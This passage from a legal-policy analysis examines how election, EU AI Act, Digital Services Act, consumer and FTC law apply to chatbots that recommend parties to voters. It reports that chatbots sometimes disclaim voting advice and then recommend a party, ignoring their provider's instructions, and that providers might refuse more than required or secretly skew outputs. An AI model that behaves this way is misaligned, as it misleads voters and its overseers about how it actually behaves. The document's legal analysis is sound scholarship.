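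A provider might also invoke the press exemption. Federal law excludes from "expenditure" any news story, commentary or editorial distributed by a broadcaster, newspaper, magazine or other periodical, unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. The Federal Election Commission has extended this protection to news and commentary on websites. A newspaper that endorses a candidate through its own chatbot has a fair claim to it. OpenAI's claim is weaker, since ChatGPT has no editors who choose what it publishes and most of its answers aren't about the news. But chatbots also summarise reporting, and it isn't obvious what a regulator would exempt.

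There are practical objections too. Nobody knows how to price a recommendation. Generating it costs the provider a fraction of a cent, while its value to the candidate depends on whether the voter follows it. The candidate may not know about the help and cannot refuse it. A rule that treated any political lean as spending would also give the party in power a pretext for investigating chatbots it disliked. Some laws avoid part of the problem by counting only spending the campaign has agreed to. South Korea's *Public Official Election Act*, for example, does not count a third person's spending against a candidate if there was no collusion.

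The most detailed proposal, in Hause Lin's *Governing AI Persuasion*, starts from a gap in the Canada Elections Act. Elections Canada, which administers the Act, treats an online message as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a placement cost, meaning a charge for advertising space or for access to an audience. A chatbot on a party's own website has no placement cost, so it needs no authorisation statement from the party, and no platform has to list it in a public register of adverts.

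Lin, who also led the *Nature* experiments on persuasion, argues that new guidance could close much of this gap without new legislation. If a party pays another website to host its chatbot, a platform to promote it, or an intermediary for each conversation, the payment would count as a placement cost. Existing advertising rules would then apply during the regulated periods before and during an election.

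The expense rules already cover more than the advertising rules. Parties and candidates must report what they spend on designing, developing and distributing online communications used in an election period, whether or not those communications are advertising. Lin proposes that they list chatbot costs separately. If a party spent $80,000 building a chatbot and $500 a day running it during a 40-day campaign, $100,000 would count towards its spending limit ($80,000 + 40 × $500), even if it had finished the development work a year before.

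Two of the proposals need Parliament's approval. One would require partisan chatbots to disclose, all year round, that they are AI and who sponsors them. The other would require sponsors, during regulated periods, to keep a record of each chatbot's instructions, including what it may promote and which claims it must not make. The record is useful because a public register can't hold every personalised conversation the way it can hold a copy of a television advert.

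These proposals apply to a party's chatbot, not to the Orchard answer. Lin would presume that a chatbot is partisan if a party, candidate or regulated third party runs it, with exceptions for neutral organisations such as news media. That presumption would not cover a general provider whose chatbot happens to favour a party.

In the proposal, Lin compares the computing cost of each conversation to a placement cost, which could widen the proposal's reach. The comparison is weak because that money pays for producing the message, not for access to an audience. If it were accepted, every free answer from an ordinary chatbot would have a placement cost, and unsponsored advice might start to look like advertising.

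### False statements and deceiving voters

Laws against false statements in elections tend to be narrow. In the UK, the Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct made to affect the result, unless the speaker had reasonable grounds to believe them and did. "Vote for Orchard" isn't a statement of fact. The reasons given for it may well be, but the offence doesn't cover false claims about policy, such as a tax promise that a chatbot invents for Lantern.

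South Korea's law covers more kinds of falsehood but applies to fewer people. Article 96 of the *Public Official Election Act* forbids those who run or write for news media from "purposely reporting an untrue fact" about an election. A prosecutor would have to show that a chatbot's provider belongs to this group and that someone there acted on purpose.

Laws against deceiving people about how to vote look more promising, because they cover errors such as a wrong polling date. Virginia prohibits giving a registered voter false information about matters such as the date, time or place of an election, but only if the speaker knows it is false and intends to impede the person's vote. The UK's offence of undue influence includes acts "designed to deceive" a voter about how an election is run, so it also requires intent.

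Such cases can fail even against humans. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy.

When a chatbot makes an error, normally no person knew about the statement before the voter read it. The provider knows that some answers will be wrong, as a newspaper knows that some articles will contain mistakes, but that doesn't mean it knows a particular polling date is wrong, let alone that it wants the voter to miss the election. The case against the provider is stronger if an election office has reported the error and the provider hasn't corrected it. Even then, carelessness is a more likely explanation than a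 plan to keep people from voting.

The law applies more easily to someone who uses the chatbot as a tool. A campaigner who posts a false polling date on many websites, hoping that chatbots will repeat it, has the knowledge and purpose that the provider lacks. The legal elements are therefore present, although it may be difficult to prove who wrote the pages.

Authorities can sometimes order content removed without proving intent. Under Article 82-4 of South Korea's *Public Official Election Act*, an election commission that finds unlawful information on a website, including a chat page, can request its deletion, and the operator must comply without delay. This works for a static post, but deleting one chatbot answer does little if the model can generate the same error for the next voter. An effective order would have to require a change to the system.

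### Laws on deepfakes

AI-specific election laws in the United States mainly target deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice) rather than voting advice. Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, counts more than 30 states with laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising. As of June 2026, federal law did not regulate the use of such media in political adverts.

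Most of these states, including New Mexico and Mississippi, require a label. Colorado and Washington also require a marker in the file's metadata. Maryland and Texas go further and prohibit realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters. Montana and Virginia let people sue over the unauthorised use of their likeness. In most states, a candidate depicted in a deepfake can sue the advert's sponsor. California lets anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties elsewhere range from small fines to prison. Satire is generally exempt, and courts overturned laws in California and Hawaii that lacked such an exemption.

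The Orchard answer doesn't imitate anyone, so it falls outside all three kinds of law. That would still be true if a synthetic voice read it aloud, unless the voice resembled a real person's. There is also no sponsor to sue and no intent to deceive, which Chiacchiaro treats as a requirement of the state laws in *Generative AI and Electoral Communications* (2025). Chiacchiaro classes these laws as rules for people who misuse AI, separate from rules for the systems themselves, and the only user here is the voter asking for advice.

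Extending the label requirement to text would not help much either. A label identifying content as AI-generated protects people who might mistake a fake video for a real one. Someone who has just typed a question into ChatGPT already knows that a machine wrote the reply, but not whether its recommendation is any good.

The federal rule on automated calls has a similar limit. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission decided that callers need a person's consent before using an AI-generated voice in a robocall. The decision affected tools such as "Ashley," which had phoned voters for a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania and could speak more than 20 languages. Chiacchiaro points out that a campaign could still offer the same abilities through a text chatbot.

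Company policy has sometimes gone further than the law. A political committee supporting Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2024, built a chatbot on OpenAI's technology that imitated Phillips's voice. The chatbot broke OpenAI's ban on campaigning tools and soon went offline. But a provider can change such a policy at any time, and the policy gives voters and rival candidates no right to enforce it.

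### South Korea's limit on ranking

Article 108-3 of South Korea's *Public Official Election Act*, added in February 2008, comes much closer to regulating the content of voting advice. It allows news media and many other organisations, except those the Act bars from campaigning, to compare the policies and promises of parties and candidates and to publish the results. Those who make such comparisons may not set up an appraisal team that favours or disfavours a particular candidate, or put candidates in order by giving them points, ranks or grades.

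The provision therefore permits comparison but forbids ranking, the next step on the scale from information to advocacy. A newspaper may write that "Harbour and Orchard want the tram line, and Lantern doesn't", but it may not give Harbour's transport plan 8 out of 10 and Orchard's 6.

The article would apply to a chatbot only if the provider counted as news media or as an organisation of the kind it covers, and the text was written with published appraisals in mind. The ban also covers making a comparison, not just publishing it, so the privacy of the conversation may not be a complete defence. A list of three parties with percentages is an order based on points, but "Vote for Orchard" names only one party, and a court could reasonably decide that a single choice is not a ranking, even though it influences the voter more directly.

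It is also unclear whether the ban covers a ranking based on a voter's own views. The newspaper's scores reflect a judgment about which policies are better and are the same for every reader, whereas a match only shows closeness to one voter's views. Read literally, "awarding points" would still cover Wahl-O-Mat's formula. The provision's apparent purpose, however, is to stop organisations from using a show of expertise to promote a candidate, and a reading based on that purpose would not cover personal matches. The second reading seems more sensible, but the text does not settle which is correct.

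South Korea's newer AI rules don't settle whether electoral law covers chatbots' voting advice either. Before the 2022 elections, the National Election Commission allowed campaigns to use deepfake videos if they labelled them and avoided falsehood and defamation, according to 한국법률일보, a Korean legal newspaper. In late 2023, parliament banned realistic AI-made sound, images and video from campaigning during the 90 days before an election and required labels on them before that period. MLex (2025) reports that two people received the first fines, of 5 million won ($3,400) each, in December 2025 for breaking the disclosure rules ahead of the June 2026 local elections.

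In April 2026, within the 90-day period, the interior minister said that election campaigning with AI was illegal whether or not it was labeled, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the Election, Fake News Using AI Will Be Severely Punished* (2026). Read literally, that statement would cover written messages. But the statutory ban concerns realistic imitations, and a chatbot that answers a voter's question isn't obviously campaigning for anyone.

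Article 108-3 also requires those who publish lawful comparisons to disclose who made the appraisal and which criteria and methods were used, and to keep all the data until six months after election day. StemWijzer could easily meet these requirements. The provider of a general chatbot could store the conversations, but it has no fixed scoring rule to disclose.

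## Applying the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the status of the Orchard answer depends on what the provider intended the system for, regardless of who paid for the message. A system intended to influence votes is high-risk, and its provider must meet many requirements before putting it on the market. High-risk systems remain legal, so the Act would regulate voting advice rather than ban it. Duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) don't depend on intention, but the strictest apply only to services with a very large audience.

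### What the election category covers

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(b), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers systems "intended to be used for influencing" the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes systems whose output people never see directly, such as software that schedules a party's rallies. *Recital 62*, on the European Commission's website, justifies the category by the risk of "undue external interference with the right to vote" and of harm to democracy.

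A voter who reads "vote for Orchard" sees the output directly, so whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on the word "intended." The Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider," as specified in the instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documentation. The definition doesn't refer to what the system does in practice. The Act calls a predictable use outside the intended purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse." The provider of a high-risk system must plan for such misuse, but misuse alone does not make a system high-risk.

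Critics thought this would leave the category almost empty. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a civil society network, placed most chatbots in the limited-risk category in *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). EPD (2025) later warned that intent is hard to prove when a system has many uses, some of them non-political.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) reach further than EPD had expected. They list dedicated AI voting guides as high-risk, and they exclude general chatbots only if these have "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections, such as clearly replying that they cannot give voting advice. A system must still be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it," so the guidelines exclude a video platform that recommends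 political clips among many others.

### Whether informing a voter counts as influencing

The Dutch regulator, the AP, has suggested that chatbots giving voting advice may be high-risk. But according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*, the AP also said that chatbots were not developed as voting aids and called on providers to prevent this use. If so, their intended purpose would seem not to include influencing votes. The AP's suggestion holds only if a provider can make a known use part of a chatbot's intended purpose by tolerating it.

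A provider could also argue that its tool informs voters rather than influencing them, because the voter supplies the views, the tool reports the nearest party, and the voter decides. The words "undue external interference" lend this argument some support, since a tool that the voter chose to consult isn't obviously external or undue. The AP maintains that StemWijzer and Kieskompas do not give voting advice, though both show voters which parties are closest to their views.

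Point 8(b) contains no word such as "undue," which weakens the argument. The European Commission accepts in its draft that political influence is legitimate, and says the category exists to make such systems trustworthy rather than to restrict them. A provider therefore can't avoid point 8(b) by showing that its influence is benign. A tool that picks one party out of fifteen is also meant to help the user choose a party, and that choice is voting behaviour.

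The Commission rejects the argument that tools only inform voters when they match them with parties. Its example of a high-risk voting guide asks people about their political preferences, compares the answers with party positions and presents the "closest match." The Commission reasons that such personalised recommendations can steer voters towards particular parties. It accepts the argument for tools that provide polling times, registration rules, civic education and "objective information on parties and candidates."

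A comparison such as "Harbour and Orchard want the tram line, and Lantern doesn't" lies between these examples. It is information about parties and may be accurate, but the Commission illustrates objective information only with a reference to official websites. An even-handed comparison should qualify as objective in the absence of clearer text, but a ranking of transport plans by quality would be much harder to defend.

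In a footnote to the voting guide example, the Commission explains that a VAA with a static questionnaire and fixed scoring is not an AI system, so the AI Act does not apply to it. StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat can therefore tell a voter that a party is a 75% match without meeting any of the requirements that an AI guide would face for the same result. This difference makes some sense, because anyone can check a fixed calculation by redoing it.

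A questionnaire that combines the two methods could fall into the category. Suppose a language model reads a voter's free-text remarks, turns them into "agree" or "disagree," and passes them to StemWijzer's formula. The model's interpretation then affects which party ranks first, even though the scoring is fixed. The Commission treats linked AI components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision, and that reasoning would probably cover this tool. There would be a better case for excluding a model that only explained what "property tax" means.

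### A general chatbot that forbids voting advice

A chatbot matches the Commission's example and is not high-risk under point 8(b) if its terms forbid voting advice and it refuses to give such advice when a voter asks.

According to the general part of the draft, the European Commission would disregard an exclusion in the terms of service if the provider's examples or product positioning promoted the excluded use. For example, a provider could not rely on a ban on voting advice in its terms if it advertised the chatbot with a picture of someone asking which party to choose. A suggested prompt on the start screen, such as "Find my party," would also be evidence that the provider promoted this use, because the provider wrote it.

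A provider may be worse off saying nothing about high-risk uses than prohibiting them. If it presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Taken literally, this could make a general chatbot high-risk for recruitment, credit scoring and several other uses as well as elections. Providers therefore have a reason to write long lists of exclusions, whether or not their systems follow them.

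### The same chatbot when it gives the advice anyway

If the terms forbid voting advice but the chatbot names a party as soon as the voter insists, the Act's definition of "intended purpose" favours the provider. The definition relies on the provider's instructions, promotional material and technical documentation, which don't include the chatbot's answer. The provider can also describe the voter's request as misuse. The European Commission equates "intended to be used" with the purpose the provider has defined.

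The condition about safeguards, however, could bring some general chatbots into the category of voting guides. A safeguard is hardly sufficient if the chatbot gives voting advice when asked a second time. Chatbots also often disclaim voting advice and then recommend a party, which falls short of a clear refusal. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, EPD interprets the draft to mean that a general chatbot without an effective safeguard can count as a voting guide. EPD welcomes this result but finds it "somewhat buried in the drafting," and asks the Commission to specify which safeguards would keep a chatbot outside the category.

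The two passages are most consistent if safeguards count as evidence of the provider's intent. A provider that trains its model to refuse, tests it before elections and corrects the failures has shown that it means to enforce its ban. If a provider learns from repeated tests that its chatbot usually recommends a party and changes nothing, its terms are no longer an honest description of the product. On this reading, a few failures would not make a chatbot high-risk. That seems right, since a determined user can get a forbidden answer from almost any model.

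This still leaves a regulator without a threshold. A chatbot that refuses in 95 of 100 test runs probably has sufficient safeguards and one that refuses in 20 probably doesn't, but the draft gives no way to judge one that refuses in 70. It also doesn't specify whether the tester may ask once, insist, or invent a story to get around the refusal, though each method would produce a different score.

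The high-risk category could work much like a ban on voting advice from general chatbots. If voting advice became part of ChatGPT's intended purpose, OpenAI would have to put a system used for millions of unrelated tasks through the high-risk procedure. Training the chatbot to refuse such requests would be far cheaper. A provider might also make its chatbot refuse more than it has to, including requests for fair comparisons, because the draft describes refusal clearly but barely describes comparison.

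The guidelines do not settle the matter, because they are a draft and will not be binding even in their final form. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. EPD expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### A dedicated AI voting guide

A dedicated voting guide is an easier case. A newspaper might rent access to a language model and launch Vote Finder, a chatbot that asks readers ten questions and then names the party closest to their views. If the newspaper advertises it for that purpose, Vote Finder falls within point 8(b) whether or not it ever changes anyone's vote, because the category does not require proof of an effect.

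The newspaper could try to use Article 6(3), which exempts some systems whose purpose is on the high-risk list. The exemption is available for a system that does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
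- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, under the supervision of the authorities, and the Commission wants the exemption interpreted narrowly. Vote Finder would not qualify, because assigning scores or rankings goes beyond a narrow procedural task and the Commission does not regard a specific recommendation as preparatory. A program that indexed manifestos by topic would probably qualify, if it needed an exemption at all. The Commission also suggests that software for polishing campaign texts already written by people could be exempt.

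No system can use the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their preferences, interests or behaviour. Vote Finder evaluates political preferences, so it profiles readers whose answers it can link to an account. An anonymous version might not process personal data, and so might not profile anyone, but it would still meet none of the four conditions. The profiling rule matters more for a tool that only selects manifesto passages for a logged-in reader. Such a tool might look preparatory, but it would lose the exemption if it chose the passages by inferring the reader's political views.

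Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The newspaper would therefore be the provider of Vote Finder, even though another company trained the model. The Commission expects most media outlets to fall outside the election category but mentions voting advice applications as a possible exception. Under Article 25, the creator of keus.nl would likewise have had the main responsibility for its invented parties, rather than Anthropic, whose model the site used, but the high-risk duties did not yet apply when the site appeared.

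The original provider normally has to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, unless the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A ban on election tools in a model company's terms can therefore keep the company's own chatbot out of the high-risk category and release the company from helping those who ignore the ban. The newspaper could then be fully responsible for Vote Finder without being able to find out how the model was trained to treat parties.

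A party's own persuasive chatbot is the clearest example of a high-risk system. The Commission's high-risk list includes a virtual spokesperson that tries to win support for a candidate. It does not include a system that drafts slogans for campaign staff to review and publish, because voters do not receive that system's output directly.

### What high-risk status would require

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the main requirements for the system. They were not written with elections in mind, so the right-hand column shows how they might apply to Vote Finder.

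| Requirement | Possible meaning for an AI voting guide |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify how the guide could mislead voters, reduce those risks and keep checking after launch |
| Data governance | Look for gaps and biases in the data, such as missing local parties |
| Technical documentation | Describe the guide in enough detail for an authority to assess it |
| Record-keeping | Log events automatically so that someone can trace a faulty match |
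| Instructions for use | Explain the guide's abilities and limits to any organisation that runs it |
| Human oversight | Enable a competent person to monitor the guide and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | State how accurate the guide is and protect it against errors and manipulation |

Before launch, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database.

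Accuracy is the hardest requirement to apply. A provider can measure how often the guide reports a party's position correctly, but the accuracy of a match depends on the chosen formula. The Dutch and German matching rules put different parties first for the same invented voter. A provider could therefore honestly promise only that its guide usually agrees with a formula it has published. Human oversight is also difficult because voters receive their matches immediately, before an editor could approve them. Editors would instead have to check samples and switch the guide off if they found a serious fault.

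These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in Annex III. France's presidential election is due before then, in spring 2027.

One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which set out in detail how providers can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

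Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly. A provider could therefore avoid the duties by launching a voting guide in November 2027 and leaving it largely unchanged. This loophole is limited, since providers often replace the underlying model, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

### Manipulation, disclosure and systemic risk

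Other parts of the AI Act already apply. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" in ways that seriously distort people's decisions. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's aim or only its effect, so a provider may breach it without intending the distortion.

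This ban probably does not cover the Orchard answer. A mistaken recommendation can change a vote without any manipulative technique, and the voter knows that the chatbot is offering advice. It is also unclear whether voting for a less suitable party counts as significant harm to the voter. The ban is much more likely to cover a party chatbot that invented a scandal about Lantern and adapted the lie to each voter's fears. A chatbot does not fall under the ban just because it is persuasive, since ordinary factual arguments can also change minds.

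The Commission's general guidelines on prohibited practices offer little help with these distinctions because, according to EPD's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act*, they lack concrete election examples.

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Cobalt, a law firm, notes that the Omnibus did not delay this duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission issued guidelines on it two weeks before that date (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). The duty adds little for people who open ChatGPT themselves, but it would help against a campaign chatbot that messages voters on an app as "Anna" and lets them assume she is a volunteer.

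The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which chatbots run. It treats the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks to society at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply even if no use of the model is high-risk.

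A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signatories must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations. This definition fits a model that campaigns could use to deceive millions of voters well, but not one that confuses the CDU with the AfD when matching a voter, because that error is not strategic. A provider might still identify one-sided advice as a further risk, given how many people use its chatbot.

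The Code also requires a provider to assign four roles within the company, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. If the provider included biased voting advice in its risk assessment, a regulator could ask who owned that risk and what resources that person had. The European Parliament points out that following the Code does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following harmonised standards.

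### Election risks under the Digital Services Act

The DSA places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Article 34 requires them to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes." Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. These duties apply without proof that the provider intended to influence an election, which is the main obstacle to applying the AI Act.

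On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties.

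ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act may not cover all of its answers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes ChatGPT as a hybrid service because it searches the web for some answers and writes others without searching. The Commission's decision does not appear to separate these functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right.

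Suppose two voters describe the same views. ChatGPT searches party websites to answer one and relies on its training to answer the other, but recommends Orchard to both. The first answer comes from the search function and clearly belongs in the risk assessment. For the second, Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest relying on Article 34's reference to a service's "related systems," which could include the chat function. This reading seems sound for voting advice, because the voter sees one product and may not notice whether it searched, and OpenAI can hardly assess the search answers without examining the model that writes them. OpenAI could reply that the legal definition of a search engine requires searching, and no court has decided the point.

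Even a narrow assessment would cover some of the problems found in tests. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that it should examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. That process may have favoured the PSOE in Spain. OpenAI will also have to account for its advertising system and publish a repository of adverts, weeks after announcing that advertisers could buy space in ChatGPT across Europe.

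Article 34 of the DSA requires companies to consider their terms and how they enforce them. If OpenAI instructs ChatGPT not to recommend candidates and the chatbot recommends one anyway, that gap is something to assess. The legal effect of such a gap is unclear under the AI Act, but under the DSA a regulator can ask what OpenAI has done about it.

The Commission's main advice on elections is in the guidelines it published in March 2024 for very large platforms and search engines. They recommend that companies whose services use generative AI base election information on reliable sources such as electoral authorities, warn users about possible errors, and direct them to official information. They also recommend labelling realistic AI-made content and testing systems for election risks before release. A company may choose other measures but should be able to show that they work equally well.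 The guidelines still appear to be in use, although the European Democracy Shield, a wider policy package from November 2025, addresses some of the same issues.

The guidelines deal mainly with false and deceptive content. A chatbot could follow their advice on sources, quote every manifesto correctly and still recommend the same party to too many voters. To address that, the Commission would have to treat skewed recommendations as an electoral risk under Article 34 itself. The article's wording is broad enough, but the Commission would need evidence of a foreseeable negative effect on the electoral process. The Dutch and German tests are evidence that chatbots give skewed advice, but not that the advice changed votes.

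If the Commission did so, OpenAI could still choose the remedy, because the DSA requires effective measures without prescribing a particular one. It could make ChatGPT refuse to give voting advice, send voters to StemWijzer, or improve the matches until they no longer favoured particular parties. In choosing, the company must take freedom of expression into account. Outside auditors will review its compliance, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also demand information without opening a full case, as it did in May 2024 when it ordered Microsoft to explain how it was managing election risks from Bing's generative AI features.

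Some other chatbots have the same duties because they are part of a larger service that does. Google Search and X have been on the Commission's list since 2023, so Google has to assess the AI answers in its search results, and X has to assess Grok where it is part of the platform. A stand-alone chatbot with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU has no such duty, even if its advice is poor. Small voting guides like keus.nl would have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from December 2027, but they will probably never be large enough for the DSA's election rules to apply.

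## Checking whether consumer, liability and data protection law can reach the advice

Consumer law has no 45-million-user threshold and doesn't depend on whether a provider meant to influence an election. But it protects people as buyers and users of services, whereas bad voting advice harms them as voters. This makes it hard to treat a chatbot that sends a Harbour supporter to Orchard like a satnav that sends drivers to the wrong town, even though the chatbot seems to fail in the same way. The most promising claims therefore concern how a provider describes its chatbot rather than which party the chatbot recommends.

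### Whether bad advice is a defect in the service

The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives consumers remedies for faulty digital services. A service must do what the contract promises and have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, taking the provider's public statements into account. The Directive also covers a free service if the provider uses the consumer's personal data for purposes other than supplying the service, such as training models.

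A voting guide that invents parties, as keus.nl did, falls short of any reasonable expectation. A court could hardly treat every departure from one formula for matching voters to parties as a defect, because reasonable formulas can disagree. But it might find a defect in a chatbot that almost never recommends the CDA, even to voters who share all of that party's positions.

Winning such a claim would achieve little. The consumer can ask the provider to fix the service, reduce the price or end the contract. Fixing the service would not change a vote already cast, and a user of a free chatbot has no price to reduce and can already leave at any time.

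### Commercial practices and transactional decisions

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more useful to a regulator, because an authority can act under it without proving loss or intent. To establish a misleading action, the authority must show a commercial practice, information that is false or likely to deceive the average consumer about the product, and a likely effect on a transactional decision. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice treated these conditions as cumulative, so a case fails if any of them is missing.

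A commercial practice is conduct by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, including a digital service. OpenAI is clearly a trader, but a hobbyist who puts a free voting guide online may not be.

A company can breach consumer law by giving wrong information to a single customer. In 2015 the Court ruled against UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had told a subscriber the wrong end date for his billing period, even though the mistake was unintentional and nobody else had received the information. But UPC's mistake concerned its own service, whereas the Orchard answer concerns political parties. A provider can therefore argue that the answer is the product itself, not a claim about the product. That argument would not work if the chatbot also said it had checked every party's manifesto when it had checked none.

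The greatest difficulty is that a vote is not a transactional decision. Such a decision concerns whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it. Choosing a party is not buying a product, even if the party's tax policy later costs the voter a lot of money.

Choosing a chatbot is closer to what the Directive covers. In *Trento Sviluppo*, a supermarket leaflet advertised a discounted laptop that a customer then could not find in the shop. The Court held that transactional decisions include those directly related to a purchase, "in particular the decision to enter the shop" (reproduced in IPPT's *CJEU defines 'misleading' and 'transactional decision' in Directive 2005/29*). A misleading leaflet can therefore break the law even if the customer buys nothing.

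By analogy, someone who subscribes to a chatbot because of a false claim about its election advice has made a transactional decision, and so has someone who opens the sales page. A free chatbot is a harder case, because the Court's shopper was on the way to a possible purchase. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive treats continuing to use a free online service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision, but the guidance isn't binding. The analogy is reasonable for a free chatbot that displays adverts and offers paid upgrades, since it works much like a shop, but weak for a charity's voting guide that has nothing to sell.

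Even on the broad reading, the false information must be likely to affect the decision to use the chatbot. The voter sees the Orchard answer only after opening the chatbot. A confidently worded but wrong match might persuade the voter to use it again, but this is a strained way to describe what went wrong.

### Claims of neutrality and accuracy

An authority has a much easier case when a provider advertises a quality that its chatbot lacks. Suppose the newspaper behind Vote Finder advertises that the guide picks the party closest to the reader's views, as measured by a published formula, 95% of the time. The authority tests the guide on 400 voter profiles, and it picks the closest party for 280, or 70%. The claim is false, it describes the results readers can expect, and it would plausibly attract some of them. The authority doesn't have to show that anyone voted differently. It can also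 demand the newspaper's evidence for the 95% figure and treat the claim as inaccurate if that evidence is inadequate.

A claim to be "politically neutral" is harder to disprove. It could mean that the provider does not deliberately favour any party, that the advice treats all parties equally, or that the chatbot recommends nobody. OpenAI referred NPR to a page that commits to keeping ChatGPT neutral, and a court might read that commitment as a goal. The Directive allows exaggeration that nobody takes literally. It treats a company's breach of a code of conduct it has signed as misleading only if the commitment was firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. A court could well apply similar reasoning to a promise of neutrality.

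A claim that a chatbot doesn't recommend candidates is easier to test, because an authority can count the recommendations. OpenAI's 2024 statement instead described the instructions OpenAI had given ChatGPT. It could be literally true even if ChatGPT often ignored them, though the average consumer would probably take it as a description of how ChatGPT behaves. The disclaimers that Erikson observed in conversations are a weaker basis for a case, because a user who reads "I can't give voting advice" and then the name of a party can see the contradiction at once.

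In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets a very similar test, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In either system, a provider can avoid the problem by promising less. If it openly advertised a chatbot that favoured Harbour, there would be little to object to under consumer law.

### Deception and unfairness under US law

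In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives the test for deception: a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) need not prove that any particular person was misled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. Information is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's decisions about a product, which, as in the EU, include the choice of a chatbot but not the choice of a party.

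The FTC has brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) cites the agency's January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer." The FTC's complaint alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. A company that sold a chatbot as an election expert without testing it would risk a similar case.

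In July 2026 the FTC proposed going further by examining the answers themselves. In a draft policy statement released for comment, the FTC (2026) warns that companies may deceive consumers by distorting AI outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. The FTC assumes that companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, to pursue the user's objectives. Under the draft, errors caused by the technology's limits are not deceptive, but understating how often they happen can be.

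Under this theory, a provider that secretly trained its chatbot to favour Orchard would face serious legal risk. Gemini's excess of AfD recommendations in the German study probably would not be deceptive, because nobody has shown that Google intended it. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC's examples also include changing outputs in response to political pressure, so a provider that quietly made its chatbot recommend Lantern less often after a senator complained could face a case. A provider that made the same change to correct a measured error would be serving the user's objective.

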